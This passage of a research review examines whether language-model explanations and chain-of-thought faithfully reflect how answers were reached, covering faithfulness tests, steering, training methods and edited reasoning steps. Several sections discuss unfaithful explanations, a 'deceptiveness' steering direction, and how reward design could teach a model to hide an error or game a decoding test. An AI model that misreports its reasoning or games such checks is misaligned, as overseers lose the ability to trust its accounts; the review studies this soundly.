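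Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the models wrote their final answers, so part of the effect may come from steering the answer token directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer. The experiment shows that pressure towards an answer can produce false supporting facts, which could explain "Square Enix", but it doesn't show how often this happens without steering.

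### How different tests would judge the explanation

Two widely used kinds of test probably couldn't distinguish an explanation that names Square Enix from one that names Nintendo. A counterfactual test changes the question in a way that changes the answer, and checks whether the new explanation mentions the change. Bhan and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a question about Carol Chomsky. The model answers "Harry Abraham Schatz" when asked for her father, and "William Chomsky" when the question adds "the spouse of". The explanation for the second answer mentions her husband, so it passes the test, even though it wrongly identifies him as Morris Halle.

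Attribution agreement compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. The game's title and the words "country" and "company" probably matter for both, whichever company the explanation names.

| Test | Explanation names Square Enix | Explanation names Nintendo |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference bridge | Fails | Passes |
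| Counterfactual change to the question | Passes if it mentions the change | Passes if it mentions the change |
| Attribution agreement | Passes if it depends on the same words as the answer | Passes if it depends on the same words as the answer |
| Decoding | Passes | Fails, unless the decoder also finds Nintendo |
| Intervention | Passes if replacing Square Enix changes the answer as predicted | Passes if replacing Nintendo changes the answer as predicted |

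Comparing the two names with the reference bridge measures only whether they are correct. Decoding and intervention can distinguish the names by what happened inside the model, but only intervention tests whether a name affected the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, and not whether an explanation reflects the process behind an answer. They say their own measure, CC-SHAP, also measures self-consistency. It uses attribution agreement to give each explanation a score between −1 and 1.

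Bhan and colleagues repeat this criticism of earlier tests and argue that theirs avoids it by examining hidden states. This is only partly true for two-hop questions, where their test compares the model's explanation with the decoder's output, which comes from the same model. The decoder's output depends on a hidden state from the original run, so it is closer to the process than another answer would be, but a match still shows only that two outputs agree. Their test for sorting news articles and legal clauses more plausibly measures faithfulness, because it removes a concept and records the effect on the prediction.

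The difference between sharing a concept and using it turns out to be large. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared five models' hidden states when they answered directly and when they answered after written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They then removed the features that were active in both runs and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

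Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Overlap was only weakly linked to Δp, though a large overlap should go with a large Δp if shared features always drove the answer. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap is evidence of self-consistency and that showing faithfulness requires a causal test.

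Their own causal test has a limit when applied to bridges. They kept only cases where both runs gave the same answer and read both hidden states at the point where the model gives it, so the shared features may include some that represent the answer itself. Removing a feature for "Japan" would make "Japan" less likely, however the model had reached that answer.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, also use interventions, but to measure a form of attribution agreement. They measure which parts of a model causally affect the answer and which affect the explanation, and score how well these parts match. This avoids testing models on unnatural inputs, which they consider a major weakness of other methods. But Bhan and colleagues object that an answer and an explanation can depend on the same parts of a model without anyone knowing what those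 parts represent. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the parts represent Square Enix.

### Testing the tests

To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce them by editing a model's knowledge. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" should then be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

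A test's score is the share of such pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher:

D = pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful) / all pairs

Here F is the rating that the test gives, and random ratings would score about 50%.

Zaman and Srivastava assume that an explanation can be faithful and wrong, since neither Berlin nor London is the capital of France. One of their counting questions asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture still gets the right answer, two, because the errors cancel.

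All seven tests run on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B often failed to beat random ratings. The tests included counterfactual changes, CC-SHAP and several that corrupt written reasoning. Those that score explanations on a continuous scale did better than pass-or-fail tests, partly because a pass-or-fail test often gives the two explanations being compared the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure.

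The method has the same gap as the Square Enix case. An unedited model would say that Paris is the capital of France, so the answer "No" shows that the edit had an effect. But the edits in the counting and multi-hop questions don't change the answer, so a model could accept the new fact and still answer from its original knowledge. The explanation labelled "faithful" would then be unfaithful, and a good test could look bad for correctly marking it as unfaithful.

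Bhan and colleagues extended this approach to compare decoding with a counterfactual test and attribution agreement, but they didn't edit the models to have known false beliefs. They used the same kind of score as in their changed-relation test, where a positive number means that explanations classified as faithful by a test better predict the model's behavior when the question changes. They altered 352 questions by supplying the first or second fact, or by changing the second relation. Attribution agreement required too much compute to run on the 27B model.

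| Change to the question | Gemma 2 model | Decoding | Counterfactual | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact supplied | 2B | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| | 9B | 0.06 | −1.10 | 0.40 |
| | 27B | 0.75 | −0.99 | not run |
| Second fact supplied | 2B | −0.44 | −0.55 | −1.23 |
| | 9B | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 27B | −0.35 | 1.25 | not run |
| Second relation changed | 2B | 0.09 | −2.62 | 1.32 |
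| | 9B | 0.17 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| | 27B | 0.31 | −0.26 | not run |

Decoding had the highest score in six of the nine settings, though in one of those six every method scored below zero. If the methods were equally good and the settings independent, decoding would score highest in 3.5 settings on average, and in six or more about 8% of the time. The settings aren't independent, because they reuse the same models and questions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Decoding's advantage is clearer over the counterfactual test, which it beat in eight of the nine settings, than over attribution agreement, which it beat in four of six.

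Only the last three rows concern right answers, and the common-cause problem affects them too. A model that got "Japan" from a shortcut may fall back on Square Enix when asked for the headquarters and give the wrong city. Decoding would then appear to have detected a pathway that the model never used for its original answer.

### Steering explanations until they pass

Bhan and colleagues also tried to make unfaithful explanations faithful. They averaged the hidden states at the end of explanations that passed their test and subtracted the average for those that failed. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states made between 9% and 11% of "shortcut learning" explanations faithful, which moved those cases to the "alternative reasoning pathway" category.

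| Share of shortcut explanations that became faithful | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness direction added | 9.3% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Hallucination direction subtracted | 7.4% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| Deceptiveness direction subtracted | 4.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

This sounds as if steering had changed how the model reached its answer. It could have done so only if the researchers steered the model while it answered, not just while it explained. They don't explicitly say that they held the answer fixed, but their published examples suggest that they did. In the example about Carol Chomsky's father-in-law, they show one answer, one set of decoder readings and two explanations. The original explanation names Morris Halle, and the steered one names Noam Chomsky, who was already in the readings.

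By definition, the decoder finds neither the stated bridge nor the reference bridge in a shortcut case. If its readings stay the same, a new explanation can be faithful only if it names an entity the decoder did find, which can't be the reference bridge. Every shortcut explanation that becomes faithful must therefore be reclassified as an alternative pathway, as Bhan and colleagues report.

One result from Bhan and colleagues doesn't fit this account. Suppose an explanation already names the correct bridge but the decoder hasn't found it. If the decoder's readings stayed fixed, the explanation could match them only by naming a wrong bridge. Yet the paper reports that these cases become reliable oracles, with a correct bridge. Perhaps the readings did change, or perhaps the steered explanation spelled the name in a way that matched them. Only 1% to 2% of these cases became faithful, so a few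 differences in spelling could account for them.

If the answer and the readings were fixed, steering changed the label without changing the process that produced the answer. The same run would count first as a shortcut that bypassed any bridge and then, after steering, as a pathway through a wrong bridge. These descriptions can't both be right. If the researchers decoded the hidden states again under steering, the process may have changed, but the new label would describe the steered run, not the original one.

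Applying these rates to each category's share of the right answers would enlarge the alternative pathway category by 32% in the 2B model, 23% in the 9B model and 22% in the 27B model, not counting cases that move between other categories.

It is also unclear how much of the change depends on faithfulness in particular. In the two larger models, subtracting the hallucination direction converted more shortcuts than adding the faithfulness direction did. A control with a random direction of the same strength, like the one Cox and colleagues used, would show how many explanations switch after any disturbance to a bridge that happens to match a name in the readings.

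### Training for faithful explanations

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) tried to improve explanations more directly in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They compared the input features that drove a model's answers with those that drove its explanations. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and treated the explanation with the closer match as the better one. The match improved without any loss of task accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought no comparable gain.

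In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) use a method that requires no training. The method estimates which input words the answer depended on, then adjusts the model's attention so that the model relies on those words while writing the explanation. They report significantly more faithful explanations across several models and benchmarks.

Both methods work on the input, and neither checks which company the model represented along the way. They would probably not distinguish Square Enix from Nintendo, because the game's title matters in either case.

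Suppose a reward is based on decoding, and the decoder finds only Square Enix. An explanation that names Square Enix would earn the reward, and one that names Nintendo wouldn't. The model would learn to name the wrong company in its explanations, and the reward wouldn't encourage it to correct the false association.

That outcome is partly useful, because an explanation that names Square Enix lets a developer find the false association and fix it, while one that names Nintendo hides it. But a user who wants to know who made the game is better off with Nintendo, so a developer might want to reward correctness as well.

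Suppose an explanation earns one point for passing the faithfulness test and one for naming the correct company, Nintendo. If the model represents Square Enix, naming Square Enix earns the first point and naming Nintendo earns the second. If correctness earns more than faithfulness, the highest-scoring explanation names Nintendo whatever the model represents, so training would teach the model to hide its error. An explanation can earn both points only if the model also represents Nintendo, but changing a name in the text may be easier to learn than changing a stored fact.

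A model could also learn to pass a decoding test without becoming more faithful. The hidden state that the decoder reads would only need to encode the company the model is going to name, even if the answer came from a shortcut. A reward based on intervention would be harder to satisfy this way, because replacing the company would have to change the answer. An explanation that names Square Enix would still be rewarded whenever the model really used Square Enix, so developers would have to correct the false association separately by training the model on who made the game.

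## Wrong intermediate steps in written reasoning

A model can also name the wrong company before it answers. If a user asks it to reason step by step, it might write that Square Enix made the game and that Square Enix is Japanese, and then answer "Japan". An explanation written after the answer can contain the same mistake, but here the name is part of the model's input when it produces "Japan", so the name can affect the answer.

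A written step is also much easier to change than a hidden state. A researcher can replace "Square Enix" with "Ubisoft" in the text, let the model continue, and see whether it answers "France". The researcher doesn't have to find how the company is represented in a vector of several thousand numbers, or worry about what else that vector represents.

Inserted text can have a large effect on a model's answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), researchers interrupted a small model at 90 points in its work on maths problems where it would have answered correctly. They added a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the answer was a particular wrong number. When they forced it to answer, it gave that wrong number in 64.4% of cases and the correct answer in 32.2%. Inserting a wrong final answer is a stronger intervention than inserting one wrong intermediate step,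 so a wrong company name would probably change fewer answers.

### How often it happens

Published rates of right answers after wrong steps range from about 1% to over 60%, partly because researchers use different denominators.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) asked ten models to answer questions using only the supplied passages. Two of the four question sets contained multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other two came from logic exams. Human annotators then checked every step in 437 traces (written chains of reasoning). Of the traces with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

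A step is "unfaithful" here if the passages don't support it, regardless of what the model computed. Pham and colleagues call support from the passages "context faithfulness" and distinguish it from "process faithfulness", which is about the model's own reasoning. In GRACE, even a true statement counts as unfaithful if the model took it from memory.

An older study found a much lower rate. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, where x and y were whole numbers below 100,000. In 1.2% of samples, an intermediate step was wrong but the final answer was right.

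The 1.2% is a share of all samples, whereas the 49.5% is a share of flawed traces only. Llama's value for 3x was wrong in 20% of samples and its value for 2y in 2%, so between 20% and 22% of samples had a wrong intermediate step. About 6% of those ended in the right answer. When both rates are calculated as shares of flawed traces, GRACE's is eight or nine times as high as Llama's, not forty times.

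The tasks probably explain much of what remains. If x is 12 and y is 5, the steps should give 36, 10 and 46. A model that writes 38 for the first step and then adds correctly gets 48. It can reach 46 only by making a second error that cancels the first, or by ignoring what it wrote. As with "father of", a wrong intermediate value in the sum almost never leads to the right result. But an unsupported statement about a passage may do no harm, especially if it is true.

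GRACE's traces are also not a random sample. Pham and colleagues generated 160,000 traces, had three language models judge them, and gave the annotators traces on which the judges disagreed. This probably left out many blatant errors, which may be more likely to lead to a wrong answer, so the 49.5% is a poor guide to how often flawed traces reach the right answer in ordinary use. The rate was 47.3% for the multiple-choice exam questions and 51.6% for the multi-hop questions, which had no options to choose from, so lucky guesses among the options don't explain the high rate.

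Two other studies use different totals. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 24 of 237 traces had a reasoning error but a right answer, though only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for that answer. In one experiment in *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), only 36.5% of 1,551 right answers came with two correct intermediate steps. The final answer didn't always depend on both steps, so some errors couldn't have affected it.

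| Traces with a wrong step and a right answer | Share of all traces | Share of traces with a wrong step | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | – | 49.5% | – |
| Ton and colleagues | 1.2% | about 6% | about 3% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 10% | – | – |
| *To Think or Not to Think* | – | – | 63.5% |

### Why the answer can still be right

Sometimes the model corrects itself. In one GRACE question, Wilton sells a bicycle while knowing very little about its condition and tells the buyer it works. The brakes turn out to be defective. According to the passage, it is fraud to sell something you know to be defective while calling it sound. Qwen3 8B first wrote that Wilton's case fitted this principle. In the next step, it wrote that knowing very little about a bicycle isn't the same as knowing it is defective, and chose the right option.

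A model can also write a wrong value and then use the right one without mentioning the change. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to work out the perimeter. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the perimeter is 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the error can't have produced the answer.

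Barez and colleagues say that such silent corrections are frequent in multi-step maths problems. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search that found them only on questions the models had probably seen in training. The models may have remembered those answers instead of correcting the errors, so it is unclear how common real silent corrections are.

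A model can also use remembered knowledge to make up for gaps in its written reasoning. Another GRACE question asks for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. Qwen3.5 27B identified the team as IF Brommapojkarna. The passages don't say where the club is based, but the model wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly answered "Stockholm Arlanda Airport". The annotators marked the step as unfaithful because the fact about Bromma came from memory.

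That fact is true, so the annotation doesn't make this a wrong-bridge case, but the club itself might. According to one of the passages, Majstorović left it after a year for a German club, so the question may be about a different team. If that team was also in Stockholm, the model got the right airport through the wrong club.

Models can also recall an answer from memory without using the steps they write. Barez and colleagues describe models that gave correct solutions to hard competition problems despite nonsensical leaps in their written work, and suggest that memorised patterns may be responsible.

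Finally, a wrong step can lead to the right answer by coincidence, which can easily happen when there are only two possible answers. In one question from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was right because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

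Only this last kind resembles the Square Enix case, because the answer follows from the wrong step. In the other kinds, the model drops the error, reaches the answer without using it, or adds a fact that the passages lack.

### A wrong step that looks informative

Coincidences of this kind are a problem for the method that Ton and colleagues propose for finding wrong steps. They assume that a correct step should make the right answer easier to predict, and measure the improvement as

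information gain at step j = E[log p(Y | Xj)] − E[log p(Y | Xj−1)]

Y is the right answer, Xj is the reasoning through step j, and E is the average over many questions. A separate model, trained for this purpose, estimates the probabilities. In the arithmetic task, the gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the method correctly picked out the third step, which Llama got right only 42% of the time.

A wrong bridge can add information about the final answer if it shares its country with the correct one, although Ton and colleagues expect a wrong step to add none even when the final answer is right. Suppose the estimated probability of "Japan" is 40% before the model names a company and 90% after it writes "Square Enix". The gain for that question is log(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.81. The gain would be the same for "Nintendo" if it also raised the probability to 90%, so the method would accept both names.

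Training that rewards only right answers also fails to penalize wrong steps. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B this way, its score on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that the passages supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded supported steps, the score was 40.1 and the share rose to 74.6%. Qwen3.5 27B judged whether the steps were supported and had also helped to label the data behind the extra reward, so the smaller model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave similar results.

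### Editing the steps

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' answers depend on their written steps, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the steps into an answer. In one task, a model reads a short program, writes down each variable's value as the program runs, and then gives the output.

Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, and the input is 3. The model writes 6 for the doubled number and 7 for the output. A researcher changes the 6 to 10 and asks for the output again. A model that relies on the written value should now answer 11, while one that works directly from the program will still answer 7.

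A model is consistent before the edit when C(m) = y, where C is the rule, m the written steps and y the answer. It is consistent after the edit when C(m\*) = y\*, where m\* is the edited steps and y\* the new answer. Somov and colleagues compared how often models were consistent before the edit with how often they were consistent both before and after it. The difference averaged around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of their four benchmarks and was smaller on the fourth.

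| | Program: before the edit | Program: before and after | Grading: before the edit | Grading: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 43% | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 24% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 16% | 83% | 70% |

In the grading task, models mark chemistry answers by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. Larger models mostly followed edits to the checklist, which they needed to calculate the grade. Qwen3 235B usually didn't follow edits to the program's variables, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself.

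A model fails this test if it ignores a false value and gives the program's real output, although a user would probably be happy with that answer. As in a silent correction, the answer is right despite a wrong written step. Failing the test shows that the answer didn't depend on that step, but the model may still have reasoned well.

Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps had mixed effects. Direct Preference Optimization, which trained models to prefer answers that followed the edits, worked better on some tasks. It raised the share of grading cases where Qwen3 8B passed both tests from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share of cases where the model passed both tests barely changed, from 31% to 29%.

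In most cases, the difference nearly disappeared when the models passed the steps to an external tool that applied the rule for them. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. That is plausible for adding up points, but the tool also changes the test, because the model only has to copy the edited steps and the tool then makes the answer depend on them. For the program task, Somov and colleagues themselves conclude that capable models had bypassed the written values.

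### Reasoning models

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so their results don't cover models that write long reasoning before they answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such models often answer correctly even after researchers insert an error that corrupts the written reasoning.

The researchers also tried several variations. In one, they added "Wait" after the error to encourage the model to reconsider. In another, they ended the reasoning immediately after the error. This second variation is the closest to the unwritten case, because the model cannot write a correction and any recovery has to take place in its hidden states.

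An error may also come too late to affect the answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes earlier findings that, on easy problems, a model settles on its answer internally well before its visible reasoning ends. If a model had already settled on "Japan", naming Square Enix afterwards would be much like naming it in an explanation given after the answer.

The evidence in the text should also affect how easily a model can recover from an error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models will recover most often from copying errors, because the correct value appears earlier in the text, and least often from errors that later steps repeat. When a model recalls the wrong company from memory, the text has no correct name to copy, and each further mention of Square Enix makes the mistake look better supported.

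Right answers are not a reliable sign of faithful reasoning either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step depends on earlier steps that its content doesn't logically require. On maths and multi-hop questions, this kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. But the measure covers only dependence on earlier steps, so it would miss a model that wrote about Square Enix and then got "Japan" directly from the question.

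### From written steps to unwritten bridges

The coincidence in the violin example works the same way when the model writes nothing down. Square Enix is based in Japan, so it leads to "Japan" whether the model writes the company's name or represents it only in a hidden state. A model can also recall the answer without written reasoning, through a shortcut from the game to its country.

A model that answers immediately can't explicitly correct a mistake, because it has no written steps to reread. Something like a silent correction could still happen between layers, if the model briefly represents Square Enix and then Nintendo. Under Bhan and colleagues' lenient matching rule, this could count as an alternative reasoning pathway even if the model derived its answer from Nintendo.

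The percentages for written reasoning are a poor guide to how often unwritten wrong bridges lead to right answers, because they depend heavily on the task and on how researchers chose the traces. The editing results are more useful because they suggest that matches between explanations and decoded bridges may overstate how often a bridge produces the answer, especially on questions that a model can answer without it. Such a match is like the consistency that Somov and colleagues measured before they edited anything, which often failed afterwards.
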